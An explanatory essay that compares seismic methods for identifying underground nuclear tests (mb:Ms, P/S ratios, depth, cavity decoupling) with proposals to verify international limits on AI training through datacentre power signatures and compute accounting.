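# Can AI training be disguised more cheaply than a nuclear test? Seismic signatures and computing signatures compared

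## What is being compared, and what would make a signature fixed?

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and since the 1960s seismologists have used that shaking to check from a distance whether states are testing weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size and provides for a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. More recently, researchers in AI governance have proposed that states could agree to limit the training of the most powerful AI models, though no such agreement is in force. They suggest that inspectors could recognise a training run by its physical effects, such as the way a data centre draws electricity.

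Both schemes involve an operator, who runs the test site or data centre, and a verifier, who judges what the operator is doing. The verifier relies on signatures, which are measurable physical effects from which an observer can infer an activity. A discriminant is a measured quantity that distinguishes one kind of source from another. Operators who want to cheat may try reshaping, which is changing the signature while still carrying out the activity.

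### Explosions among earthquakes

The National Academies' *CTBT Monitoring Technical Challenges that Drive Research*, citing a 1985 estimate, puts the world's earthquakes at about 7,000 a year of magnitude 4 or more and about 68,000 of magnitude 3 or more, or 186 a day. Lowering the threshold to magnitude 2.5 raises the daily figure to 572. A one-kiloton explosion in close contact with the surrounding rock can register at about magnitude 4.3, so thousands of earthquakes a year are similar in size to a small test. Quarry blasts, landslides and volcanic eruptions add smaller events.

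Each of these sources sends out several kinds of wave. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. They are the fastest, at about 6 km a second in typical crustal rock. S waves shear the rock sideways, travel only through solids and reach about 3.5 km a second. Both are called body waves because they pass through the Earth's interior. When body waves reach the surface, they generate surface waves, whose motion dies away with depth. If those crustal speeds held all the way to a station 600 km from the source, the P wave would arrive after 100 seconds and the S wave after about 171. An analyst can use that gap to estimate roughly how far away the source is.

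One seismic event yields several measurements of size. The magnitude mb comes from the onset of short-period P waves, and the magnitude Ms from long-period surface waves. Explosions and earthquakes divide their energy differently among the waves, so comparing mb with Ms, or P with S, can be used to tell them apart. At every sharp boundary in the rock along the way, some P energy turns into S energy and some S energy into P, so a recording mixes the effects of the source with those of the path.

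Detection means establishing that something happened, and identification means establishing what it was. Software compares the signal's average strength over a short window with its average over a long one and records a detection when the ratio passes a set level. Analysts and further software then match arrivals at different stations to a single event and locate it. A detection on its own proves little. In December 1995, when the treaty's data centre was still a prototype, only 5 per cent of the detections at its primary stations became part of a published event.

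Identifying an event requires more information from the signal than any other step, so the smallest event that a network can confidently identify is larger than the smallest it can locate. The National Academies describe identification as largely a process of elimination. If a source under a continent is deeper than 10 km, people did not cause it. If a source is under the ocean and there is no sound of an oscillating gas bubble in the water, analysts conclude that it was not a nuclear test. Radioactive debris would be the most direct evidence of a test, but testers normally try to contain it underground. For the remaining events, the verifier must weigh the chance of missing a test against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags.

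### Training runs among other computing

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights using data, and inference runs the finished model to get outputs. Operators mostly use GPUs (graphics processing units) for both, because these chips perform many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of such chips, connected by fast links, for weeks or months.

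A training run repeats one cycle, the iteration. The chips take a batch, a set of training examples that they process together. In the forward pass they compute the model's predictions for the batch and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. In the backward pass they compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. In the common arrangement where each group of chips has handled only its own share of the batch, the groups then exchange their gradients and combine them. Last, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of weight, updates the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write the cycle as

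$$g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i)), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

where W_i stands for the weights at iteration i, X_i for the batch, f for the model, L for the loss and u for the optimizer's rule, which may draw on earlier gradients as well as the latest one. They suggest that inspectors could check whether code that an operator declares as training has this structure.

Engineers have some freedom in arranging the cycle. If a batch is too large for the chips' memory, they can split it into smaller pieces, run the forward and backward passes on each, add up the gradients, and update once at the end. This technique, gradient accumulation, puts more computing between updates. Large runs usually use synchronous training, in which all the chips go through the cycle in step and wait at each iteration for the slowest. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson,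 Baker and Graham, 2026), a large run alternates heavy computing with lighter communication about once a second, a rate known as the iteration cadence.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so the weights don't change and the chips have no gradients to exchange, though a large model spread over several chips still needs links between them. A language model first processes the user's prompt in a short burst (prefill), then generates the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time (decode). Serving software admits new requests and drops finished ones at every step (continuous batching), so the work keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model decoding as fluctuation across a broad band of frequencies. They based this choice on how serving software schedules work and had no measured traces from a large facility to check it against.

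In a declared data centre, the chips are visibly drawing power, and the difficulty is identifying what they are computing. A verifier has to find an undeclared data centre first. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat these tasks separately in *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven of the eight would put inspectors on site, and four would use verification devices outside the chips. As the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first, because satellite images may stop being reliable for sites below about 10 megawatts.

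They think the declared site is the easier problem because an inspector who cannot tell what the chips are doing can, as a last resort, have the power cut. On that view, the benefit of recognising training is that permitted work can go on. A verifier with poor discriminants can still resort to a power cut, but few operators would agree to that in advance.

### The proposals to recognise training

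Shavit's early and detailed proposal for verifying rules on training relied on inspecting chips and records, not on any outside signature. Firmware on each chip would save copies of the weights in its memory at random moments. The operator would record each training run, and inspectors would check that the saved weights on a sample of chips matched the records. Identification was still a problem, because the same chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw "no straightforward way" to determine whether a given chip was training a neural network. Until someone found one, he wrote, some fraction of chips would have to be exempt from the logging.

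He also pointed out a limit that applies to any physical signature. Training a model for a harmful purpose needs the same hardware as training one for a beneficial purpose, and the runs differ at most in code and data. A power meter might therefore show that a run took place, but not whether the rules allowed it.

Baker and colleagues took up the outside view two years later, in a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer-reviewed. They make a familiar arms control argument for verification, that a state limiting its own AI development may lose ground to a rival that secretly carries on, so neither will accept limits it cannot check. They set out six layers of checks, two of which use devices outside the chips. Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors would record quantities such as power draw. External devices have a security advantage because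 both parties could examine a simple sensor before anyone installs it, whereas an inspector who relies on features built into the chip has to trust its designer and manufacturer. However, the verifier must infer the chip's behaviour "from the outside", with limited precision.

One use they propose for such sensors is compute accounting, which works like an audit. Suppose a declared data centre holds 10,000 chips, giving it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can document work worth 5 million, the verifier will want to know what the chips did for the other 2.2 million. But useful output per chip-hour varies, and utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the workload, the hardware and how engineers implemented it. A large gap may therefore mean secret training or merely inefficient code.

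Baker and colleagues therefore suggest, as one of three approaches, that the verifier count only those chip-hours whose physical signature matches a declared workload. They note that an operator might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the signature of the full job, and could then use the remaining hours for something else. They don't settle whether such spoofing is feasible, and they recommend testing it. Unlike an operator who hides training directly, this one would use a lawful job as the disguise.

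In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) listed as unsolved whether computing jobs can be reliably sorted into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. They treated cheating as a separate difficulty, since a customer could add noise to a job's hardware use or split the job across accounts, providers and clusters. A classifier that works well on honest jobs may be little help with dishonest ones, whose operators have a reason to disguise them. Kimpson and colleagues include this incentive in their test, in which the verifier reads a meter that the operator does not control and must decide whether the site is running its declared inference or has replaced it with a training run.

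### Four questions for any signature

A signature is fixed if an operator cannot avoid it while carrying out the activity, or can remove it only at a high cost. Whether a signature is fixed depends on four questions.

**Can the activity be done without the signature?** The answer depends on how broadly the activity is defined. "Training" may mean a synchronous run of one large model on thousands of chips, or any procedure that adjusts weights by gradients. A signature might be unavoidable under the narrow definition but optional under the broad one. Similarly, "a nuclear test" could mean detonating a device packed tightly in hard rock, or in any setting an engineer can construct. An agreement bans the broad category, but much of the evidence about signatures comes from narrow ones.

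**How hard is the signature to change?** Disguising a training run can slow it in at least two ways. The chips may take longer to process the same number of training tokens, and the model may need more tokens to reach the same loss. A schedule can keep the chips fully busy and still teach the model less per token, so measuring speed alone may make a disguise appear to have no drawback. For a nuclear test, the burdens include excavation, delay and the risk that radioactive gas escapes. In either field, the size of the burden matters only relative to the operator's resources. Doubling the computing bill might put a run out of reach if it is already at the limit of a country's chips, but be a minor expense for a small run.

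**Can lawful activity produce the same signature?** Quarry blasts can resemble nuclear tests on a seismometer, even when their operators have no intention to deceive. In a data centre, a load unrelated to training may happen to cycle at a similar rate. Kimpson and colleagues say plainly that their meter detects a periodic schedule, not training as such. Innocent look-alikes also matter because monitoring repeats the same decision so often. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 68,000 earthquakes a year would raise 680 false alarms. One that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the five-minute windows at a single honest data centre would raise about three a day, so the verifier would need a rule for combining windows before acting on any of them. A cheat could also blame an alarm on an innocent look-alike.

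**Can it be measured without trusting the operator?** Sensors closer to the source generally give a cleaner signal but require more cooperation. For decades after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 pushed testing underground, states did not allow monitoring stations on their territory for this purpose, and analysts worked mainly with waves that had travelled more than 2,000 km. The CTBT allows stations inside a country. These can pick up stronger waves from small events, but the waves pass through crust that varies by region, so analysts have to calibrate each region before they can interpret the signals in detail. In a data centre, a few ordinary meters can measure the building's power supply, but cooling and other equipment blur the reading. Placing a sensor between each of thousands of chips and its power supply would avoid this, but may require redesigning the servers. Even with building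 meters, someone has to check that the site has no hidden cable or unmetered generator.

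## Why do explosions and earthquakes send out different seismic waves?

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the surrounding rock in far less than a second. The hot gas presses almost evenly on the walls of the cavity and pushes the rock beyond outward in every direction. Before an earthquake, geological forces strain rock for years. When friction on a fault gives way, the blocks on either side slide past each other within seconds and release the strain by shearing. Most of the differences that seismologists use to identify a source come from this difference in how the rock moves.

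### A push and a slip

If the push were perfectly even and the rock perfectly uniform, nothing would move sideways, and an explosion would send out P waves alone. Each wave would begin with a compression, whichever way it travelled. A slipping fault pushes the rock ahead of each block and pulls on the rock behind it. Its P waves therefore leave in four lobes, two beginning with compression and two with stretching, and the shearing sends out much stronger S waves. In uniform rock, the strongest P wave from a fault is smaller than the strongest S wave by the cube of the ratio of their speeds. With the crustal speeds of 3.5 and 6 km a second, that gives

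$$\frac{A_P}{A_S} = \left(\frac{v_S}{v_P}\right)^3 = \left(\frac{3.5}{6}\right)^3 \approx 0.20$$

where A stands for the amplitude of each wave and v for its speed. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, likewise puts the P waves of an earthquake at about 20 per cent of the S-wave level.

The sources also differ in size and duration. An explosion's cavity is typically tens of metres wide and forms almost at once. The fault that slips in a magnitude 5 earthquake may be 3 km long and take about a second to rupture, so waves from its two ends reach a station at different times. A one-second delay has little effect on waves with a period of 20 seconds, so they add up, but waves with a period of one second partly cancel. An earthquake therefore sends out relatively more energy at long periods than an explosion does.

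Both differences affect surface waves. Love waves, which shake the ground from side to side, need horizontal shearing, so an ideal explosion produces none. Rayleigh waves, which move the ground up and down as well as back and forth, can arise from P waves alone when these meet the surface at a slant. An explosion therefore produces Rayleigh waves, but they are usually weak because it generates little long-period energy and almost no S waves.

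The four lobes offer a simple test. If any station records a P wave that begins with stretching, the source was probably an earthquake. Compression at every station is weaker evidence of an explosion, because there may be no station where an earthquake's stretching would have shown, and the direction of the first movement is hard to read in a weak signal.

### Comparing body waves with surface waves

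Seismologists compare mb, measured from P waves with a period of about one second, with Ms, measured from Rayleigh waves with a period of about 20 seconds. They write this comparison as mb:Ms. In the 1960s seismologists noticed that presumed nuclear explosions generally had a smaller Ms than earthquakes with the same mb. Both scales are logarithmic, so a one-unit difference means a tenfold difference in amplitude.

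In *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination*, Stevens and Day (1985) tried to explain why mb:Ms separates explosions from earthquakes. They compared three-dimensional simulations of six earthquakes with eight models of explosions in different materials, four based on measurements and four on computation. They attributed the success of mb:Ms to four factors.

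The larger of the two effects expressed in magnitude units is the difference in source spectra, meaning how each source divides its energy between short and long periods. For large events, it separates explosions from earthquakes by about 0.5 magnitude unit, roughly a factor of three in amplitude. The effect vanishes below mb 4.5, probably because a small fault ruptures in well under a second, so even one-second waves from its two ends arrive nearly in step, much as waves from an explosion do.

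The difference between an explosion's push and a fault's slip, which seismologists call a difference in focal mechanism, adds about 0.35 unit on average. Earthquakes also scatter by 0.5 unit either way, because a fault's orientation determines how strong a P wave it sends towards distant stations. Some earthquakes send those stations strong P waves and weak Rayleigh waves, so they resemble explosions.

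The rock around the source matters too. Stevens and Day found that the ratio of surface-wave to body-wave amplitude grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\rho\,\alpha^3}$$

where ρ is the density of the rock and α the speed of P waves in it. Suppose an explosion takes place in soft rock with a density of 2.0 g/cm³ and a P-wave speed of 3 km a second, and an earthquake in harder rock with 2.7 g/cm³ and 6 km a second. The expression is then 3.3 times larger for the earthquake, which raises its Ms relative to its mb by about 0.5 unit. An explosion in the harder rock would lose that part of the separation.

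The last factor is an echo called pP, the part of the P wave that travels upward, reflects off the ground surface and follows the direct P wave down into the Earth. Reflection turns compression into stretching, so the echo's effect on the signal depends on its delay. For a steady one-second wave and a perfect reflection, an echo delayed by half a second doubles the amplitude, because its stretching coincides with that of the direct wave. An echo delayed by a tenth of a second cancels part of the direct wave and reduces the amplitude to about 0.6 of its original value. In rock with a P-wave speed of 3 km a second, these delays correspond to source depths of 750 m and 150 m.

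Testers normally bury larger devices deeper to contain the gas, so the echo tends to raise the mb of large tests and lower that of small ones, while Ms hardly changes. Stevens and Day concluded that the interference improves mb:Ms for large, deep explosions but may degrade it or make it fail for small, shallow ones. They expected the method to separate most explosions from earthquakes, with some overlap at small magnitudes, provided that analysts corrected for regional differences in the path.

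A variant compares P waves at two frequencies and needs no surface waves. According to *Identifying Seismic Events*, it works better for explosions in hard rock, while mb:Ms works better in soft rock. The echo also helps the variant but degrades mb:Ms. However, the variant is more sensitive to noise and to regional differences in how quickly waves fade.

### From a discriminant to a screening rule

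The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna receives the recordings of the treaty's network and publishes a list of the events that its analysts have reviewed. It then screens out events that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear. Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events in Sweden*, give the current mb:Ms rule, which they take from the IDC's processing manual. The IDC screens out an event if

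$$m_b - M_s + 1.96\,\sigma_M < 0.64$$

Here σ_M is the measurement uncertainty. Adding 1.96 times this uncertainty ensures that the IDC removes an event only if it is clearly on the earthquake side.

Take two events that both have an mb of 4.0, with an uncertainty of 0.1.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| mb | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ms | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| mb − Ms | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| mb − Ms + 1.96 × 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
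| Result | screened out as earthquake-like | stays on the list |

A and B have equally strong P waves, but A's Rayleigh waves have five times the amplitude of B's. If A's uncertainty were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the sum would be 0.79 and A would also stay on the list.

A real event at an apatite mine in north-west Russia in March 2022 had exactly the same magnitudes as A, and the IDC screened it out. The closest real match to B is North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009) gives it an mb of 3.94 and an Ms of 2.83.

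An event that the IDC does not screen out may still have an innocent cause. Alvizuri and colleagues describe an mb 4.7 event at the Kiruna iron mine in Sweden in 2020. Their slides give its Ms as 3.9 in one place and 3.0 in another, but with either figure mb exceeds Ms by more than 0.64, and the IDC did not screen the event out. When they compared the recorded waves with those from millions of simulated sources, the best match was a source that contracted, as a collapsing mine would.

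Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* that the reviewed list has usually held between 34,000 and 39,000 events a year since 2009. The IDC doesn't screen events below mb 3.5, which make up about 35 per cent of the total. It screens out 32 per cent and has too little data to score 19 per cent. For the remaining 14 per cent, roughly 5,000 events a year, the IDC could calculate at least one score, but none was good enough to screen the event out, and nobody regards all these events as suspected tests.

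Besides mb:Ms, the IDC scores depth and, for events at sea, underwater sound. One positive score is enough to screen out an event, even if another score contradicts it, so each criterion needs a very low chance of misclassifying an explosion as an earthquake.

Where to draw the line between explosions and earthquakes is partly a political question. Taylor (1995) explains in *A Review of Broadband Regional Discrimination Studies of NTS Explosions* that the best line depends on how likely a test is beforehand and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose one event in 10,000 is a nuclear test. A line that gives the two groups equal weight then makes sense only if missing a test is about 10,000 times as bad as wrongly suspecting an earthquake. If governments consider a missed test even worse than that, they should accept more false alarms.

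### P against S at high frequency

Surface waves from small events are often too weak to measure at distant stations. The P/S ratio, which is the strength of P waves relative to S waves, is easier to measure for these events if a station lies within about 2,000 km. At these regional distances, the waves travel through the crust and the top of the mantle below it. Seismologists name them by route. Pn and Sn travel just below the crust, Pg travels within it, and Lg is a strong train of S waves that the crust guides sideways.

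The P/S ratio separates explosions from earthquakes well at frequencies above about 2 Hz, but poorly at lower ones. Mark Fisk, a seismologist whose work Bowers and Selby review, proposed an explanation in 2006. Every source has a corner frequency, above which its output falls steeply. Fisk suggested that the S waves from an explosion in hard rock have the same kind of spectrum as the P waves, but a corner frequency that is lower by the ratio of the two wave speeds. If P waves travel at 6 km a second and S waves at 3.5, an explosion with a P-wave corner at 10 Hz would have an S-wave corner at about 6 Hz. If strength falls in inverse proportion to the square of frequency above each corner, as in common models of explosions, then at high enough frequencies the P/S ratio is about 2.9 times its low-frequency value.

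On this account, analysts have to measure at frequencies near or above the P-wave corner frequency. Smaller explosions have higher corner frequencies, so analysts need to measure them at higher frequencies. High-frequency waves fade faster as they travel, which is one reason a station near the source is valuable.

The path the waves travel complicates this measurement more than it does for surface waves. Small irregularities in the crust scatter P and S waves at several hertz but have little effect on 20-second surface waves, whose wavelengths are tens of kilometres. In one case that Bowers and Selby cite, the strength of P waves between 1 and 3 Hz varied by up to a factor of eight among sensors of a single array in Norway, while the S waves varied little. The P-to-S ratio might therefore indicate an explosion at one sensor and an earthquake at the next.

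Analysts correct for this by collecting the P/S ratios of past earthquakes around each station and mapping how the typical value varies from place to place. For a new event, they look up the typical ratio for its location and test how far the measured ratio departs from it. The IDC's procedure uses the band from 6 to 8 Hz and stations between 3 and 17 degrees from the source, or about 330 to 1,900 km. Where it has no earlier earthquakes, it uses the global average for earthquakes, with a larger uncertainty. Averaging over several stations also helps.

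Some errors occur before anyone calculates a ratio. An automated process once paired the P wave of a nearby earthquake with the S waves of Pakistan's nuclear test of 28 May 1998, so the test looked like an earthquake.

Taylor reviews the most thorough early comparison, from the western United States, where seismologists knew which events were nuclear tests. He and his colleagues tried twelve discriminants on 233 explosions at the Nevada Test Site and 130 earthquakes, with magnitudes between about 2.5 and 6.5, using four stations 200 to 400 km from the test site. At a single station, individual discriminants misclassified from a few per cent to 40 per cent of events. Averaging over the four stations lowered the worst rate to 25 per cent. These rates cover only events with usable measurements, usually between half and three-quarters of the total.

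At the low frequencies of that comparison, the ratio of Lg to Pg overlapped so much between explosions and earthquakes that the results were inconclusive. A later study of the same region found that the ratio performed significantly better at 6 to 8 Hz. Combining several discriminants also reduced the errors. Most of the events that were still misclassified had noisy recordings at very few stations, but a few were well recorded. The studies covered one geological region with excellent records, and a verifier monitoring a country with no history of testing would start with much less data.

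The IDC calculates a P/S score but does not use it, because the treaty organisation's working group on verification decided against it on the grounds that it increases the risk of screening out an explosion. When a single favourable score is enough to screen out an event, that risk outweighs the help the score would give in screening out earthquakes. A verifier who uses P/S ratios to pick out events for closer study takes less risk, because a misleading ratio does not by itself screen out an event.

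### Why depth works in one direction only

A source deeper than 10 km cannot be a test, so analysts can rule out many earthquakes without knowing how the source worked. This works for small events as well as large ones if enough stations record clear signals.

The depth of a seismic event is hard to measure. Analysts locate an event from the times at which P waves reach several stations. The waves that reach distant stations leave the source steeply downward, so if the source were 6 km deeper, they would reach all those stations about a second earlier. The same would happen if the source were at the original depth but went off a second sooner, so the two cases can hardly be distinguished from arrival times alone. Nearby stations help, but even with stations at regional distances, estimates are typically unreliable for depths of less than 50 km.

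The echo pP gives a better measure, because its delay behind the direct P wave depends mostly on depth. For waves travelling almost vertically at 6 km a second, the delay is about 10 seconds for a source 30 km down and 3.3 seconds for one at 10 km. At 1 km the delay is only a third of a second, and the echo merges with the direct wave. Analysts can check a suspected echo by its strength, since an earthquake at a given depth should produce a predictable ratio of pP to P at each station. If at least three distant stations show plausible echoes, analysts can test whether the ratios fit. But Bowers and Selby report that picking out echoes routinely has proved harder than seismologists expected.

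The IDC allows for these uncertainties. Its trial criterion for removing an event required 97.5 per cent confidence that the source was deeper than 10 km, plus a margin for errors in the model of the Earth. With a margin of 20 km, for example, the calculated depth would have to be more than 30 km. In a 2002 assessment, about 15 per cent of reviewed events met the criterion.

The depth cut-off is based on the limits of drilling, not on the waves themselves. The deepest nuclear explosion up to 1988 took place about 2.5 km down, and testers usually placed weapons of up to 150 kilotons less than 1 km deep. Almost nobody has drilled deeper than 10 km for any purpose, and *Identifying Seismic Events* describes the exceptions as few, well known and hard to hide. A bomb at 15 km would still push outward on all sides, and its P waves might look like any other explosion's, but an analyst who relied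 on depth would mistake it for an earthquake. Depth is a safe criterion as long as drilling that far, with a hole wide enough for a device, remains too difficult to do in secret.

Shallow depth does little to identify a seismic source, which may be a nuclear test, a quarry blast, a collapsing mine or an ordinary earthquake. For example, short-period Rayleigh waves near the station are good evidence that a source lies within about 3 km of the surface, but they do not show that it was an explosion.

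An earthquake near China's test site at Lop Nor on 13 March 2003 showed how hard such a case can be to identify. It had an mb of 4.3, and its P waves were simple and began with compression at every distant station that recorded them. Seismologists identified it as an earthquake by modelling the Rayleigh waves at 16 stations. They found a fault about 6 km down that dipped at 40 degrees, with one block riding up over the other. A fault at that angle sends compression steeply downward, towards the distant stations. At so shallow a depth, pP is hard to separate from P, and the Rayleigh waves can be weak at some periods. The seismologists measured an Ms of 3.63, which is 0.67 below the mb. Today's screening rule would keep the event on the list even with no measurement error.

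### Observation ahead of theory

Bowers and Selby, who worked at Blacknest, the British centre for monitoring nuclear tests, caution that mb:Ms and P/S ratios rest first on observation rather than on the physics of the source. Models of earthquakes explain the recorded waves reasonably well, but models that represent an underground explosion as a simple source in elastic rock do not. Six years later Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, still described the physical basis of the criterion as "not fully understood".

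Seismologists expected explosions to send out almost no Love waves, but in the early 1960s they recorded strong ones from some tests. Explosions also produce more S waves than a push equal in all directions would. Bowers and Selby list several possible causes. P waves may turn into S waves at the ground surface, and short-period Rayleigh waves may scatter into S waves. Cracks may open around the cavity. Layers of rock near the surface may fly up and fall back, which seismologists call spall. Fisk's explanation of the P/S ratio fits many of the measurements, but it does not show which of these processes produces the S waves.

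Surface waves are also hard to explain, because an explosion can release strain already present in the surrounding rock, adding something like a small earthquake. After India's test of 11 May 1998, every station that recorded Rayleigh waves recorded them upside down compared with those from a simple explosion. The released strain had apparently produced stronger Rayleigh waves than the explosion itself. Of 71 presumed tests at the Soviet site at Shagan River, four showed the same reversal in all directions. Yet the Indian test still had an unusually low Ms for its mb, as do other explosions with such anomalies. Bowers and Selby point out that if released strain can dominate the Rayleigh waves, it is unclear why mb:Ms works for explosions of any size.

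Even the idea that explosions are richer in high frequencies has exceptions. Taylor compared the spectra of Lg waves in the western United States and found that small earthquakes produced more high-frequency energy than small explosions. This difference was still one of the better ways to tell the two apart at low magnitudes, but anyone relying on the simple theory would have mistaken one for the other. The method also consistently misclassified a few explosions that testers had buried deeper than necessary to contain the gas.

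Fitted rules can also agree where the data are good and diverge elsewhere. Nowroozi's 1986 study, *On the Linear Relation Between mb And Ms for Discrimination*, derived a dividing line from 83 explosions and 72 earthquakes in Eurasia. The IDC's earlier screening line was Ms = 1.25mb − 2.2, and its present rule, without the margin for uncertainty, amounts to Ms = mb − 0.64. The three lines put the boundary at an Ms of 5.26, 5.30 and 5.36 for an event of mb 6, but at 1.90, 2.80 and 3.36 for one of mb 4. Some difference is natural, since Nowroozi wanted to separate two groups and the IDC wants to avoid dismissing an explosion. Only the present rule would keep event B in the example above on the list. The 2006 North Korean test was just on the earthquake side of the IDC's earlier line.

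Seismologists also drew these rules from a biased sample. Most underground tests took place at a few sites, in a limited range of rocks. Testers generally buried their devices deep enough to contain the radioactivity and gave little thought to whether anyone would detect the seismic waves. Someone violating the treaty would probably plan the test mainly to avoid detection, and might use a site where no one had ever recorded an explosion.

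## Can a country testing a bomb change those waves, and at what cost?

A country that wanted to test in secret could try to weaken the waves from its explosion or make them look like the waves from something else. Researchers have openly debated such schemes since 1959, when the idea of muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity first appeared. In an appendix to the US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a panel of seismologists assessed the main schemes and found most of them impractical. The panel took muffling and the use of mining blasts as cover more seriously.

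### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, and much of its energy melts and deforms that rock. Seismologists call such an explosion well coupled. If the device explodes in a large enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas instead. The rock gives a little and springs back, so the waves that leave are weaker. This is called decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times weaker the waves become.

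The main evidence comes from two American explosions in a salt dome in Mississippi. The first, Salmon, had a yield of 5.3 kilotons and left an open cavity in the salt. In 1966 the United States set off a second device, Sterling, inside that cavity, with a yield of 0.38 kilotons. Seismologists calculated a decoupling factor of 72, give or take 8, and a later re-examination of the data concluded that a bigger cavity would not have raised it much above 70. In units of magnitude, a factor of 70 takes away

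$$\Delta m = \log_{10} 70 \approx 1.85$$

At the low frequencies that analysts use for mb and Ms, the cavity should weaken both kinds of wave about equally. Event B in the previous section, with an mb of 4.0 and an Ms of 2.9, would drop to 2.15 and 1.05, and the difference would still be 1.1. Decoupling therefore makes a nuclear explosion look like a smaller explosion, not like an earthquake. But distant stations could not measure an Ms of 1.05, so the verifier could not apply the discriminant.

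The panel concluded that nobody could fully decouple a 70-kiloton test, and that the treaty's network would confidently detect the signal of a one-kiloton test anyway. It therefore rejected the claim, which some commentators attributed to Sterling, that a 70-kiloton test could pass for a one-kiloton test and so escape detection.

In 1976 the Soviet Union tried a larger decoupled explosion at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, firing 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity left by a 64-kiloton explosion. The yield was too large for the cavity, so the salt did not simply spring back, and the decoupling factor was only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the event, which had a magnitude of 4.06. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that the cavity hid what appears to be the same explosion from observers outside the USSR. The readings that the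 National Research Council used to calculate the factor, from stations 785 to 2,760 km away, contradict this.

Computer models overestimated the decoupling factor for both tests. Just before Sterling, a calculation gave about 125. Modellers later adjusted their codes to reproduce the measured 72, but the adjusted codes gave 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times too high. A government planning a secret test would have to rely on such calculations or run trials that someone might detect. It would also have to trust its weapon designers, because a device that yielded more than planned would be only partly decoupled.

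Very large cavities are easiest to make in salt, usually by pumping in fresh water and pumping out brine, but removing each cubic metre of salt takes about seven cubic metres of water. The country must then dispose of the brine, and large cavities at depth have often collapsed. Many countries lack suitable salt. Soviet explosions left eight cavities that could fully decouple an explosion of a kiloton or more, but all are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, in areas with so few earthquakes that any tremor would attract attention. No country is known to have tested a nuclear device in a mined salt cavity.

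Hard rock is more common, but excavating it costs more and leaves a heap of rubble to hide. It is also full of cracks that can let radioactive gas escape. An ordinary explosion melts some of the rock, which helps to seal it, but a decoupled explosion doesn't. Small chemical explosions in hard rock have reached decoupling factors of 20 to 40. The panel thought that a country anxious not to be caught would assume a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and would not attempt more than half a kiloton.

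Other specialists disagree, and have proposed that a country could hide tests well above a kiloton in cavities like the very large ones industry already makes for storing oil and gas. The panel answered that many of these are too shallow to contain the gas from an explosion, or are full of brine, in which an explosion would be well coupled. Experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical above 10 kilotons, so the dispute is mostly about yields from 1 to 10 kilotons. In that range, the panel called decoupling factors of 50 to 100 "not credible" for the countries that most concerned the United States.

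### Why the muffling is weaker at high frequencies

A cavity weakens low-frequency waves more than high-frequency ones. A well-coupled explosion deforms a wide zone of rock, so it behaves like a large source with a low corner frequency, while an explosion in a cavity behaves like a smaller source with a higher one. In calculations that the panel reproduces, a 10-kiloton explosion has a corner frequency of 2 Hz when well coupled and 12.5 Hz when fully decoupled. Between these frequencies, the output of the well-coupled explosion falls as frequency rises but that of the muffled one does not, so the gap between them narrows. The decoupling factor is about 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 near 10 Hz. For a one-kiloton explosion, it falls to 30 at about 15 Hz and to 10 at about 25 Hz.

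A verifier can use this only with stations close enough to record the high frequencies before they fade. Stations often record frequencies up to 20 Hz where the rock transmits waves well, and the panel said this is true of most of Russia, the areas around the Chinese and Indian test sites, and all of North Korea. It added that a verifier there may not even need the high frequencies, because a one-kiloton explosion whose waves are weakened 70 times still looks like a well-coupled explosion of about 15 tons, which the treaty's network can detect at the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya.

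The higher corner frequency also has a drawback for the verifier. If Fisk's explanation of the P/S ratio is right, the ratio identifies an explosion only at frequencies near or above its P-wave corner. For the muffled 10-kiloton explosion, that means about 12.5 Hz or more, but the IDC measures the ratio between 6 and 8 Hz. A cavity could therefore make the explosion harder to identify in the usual band, though higher frequencies recorded at a nearby station might still identify it.

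### Hiding in an earthquake, or imitating one

Another proposal is to fire the device just after a large earthquake nearby, so that the earthquake's waves hide those of the test. The strength and type of the explosion's signal stay the same. A tester would have to put the device in place, wait for years in most regions, and then decide very quickly whether an earthquake was large and close enough. Analysts have several ways to separate the two signals. For example, they can look at frequencies where a small explosion is relatively strong and a large earthquake is weak, or use an array of sensors to sort waves by direction and speed.

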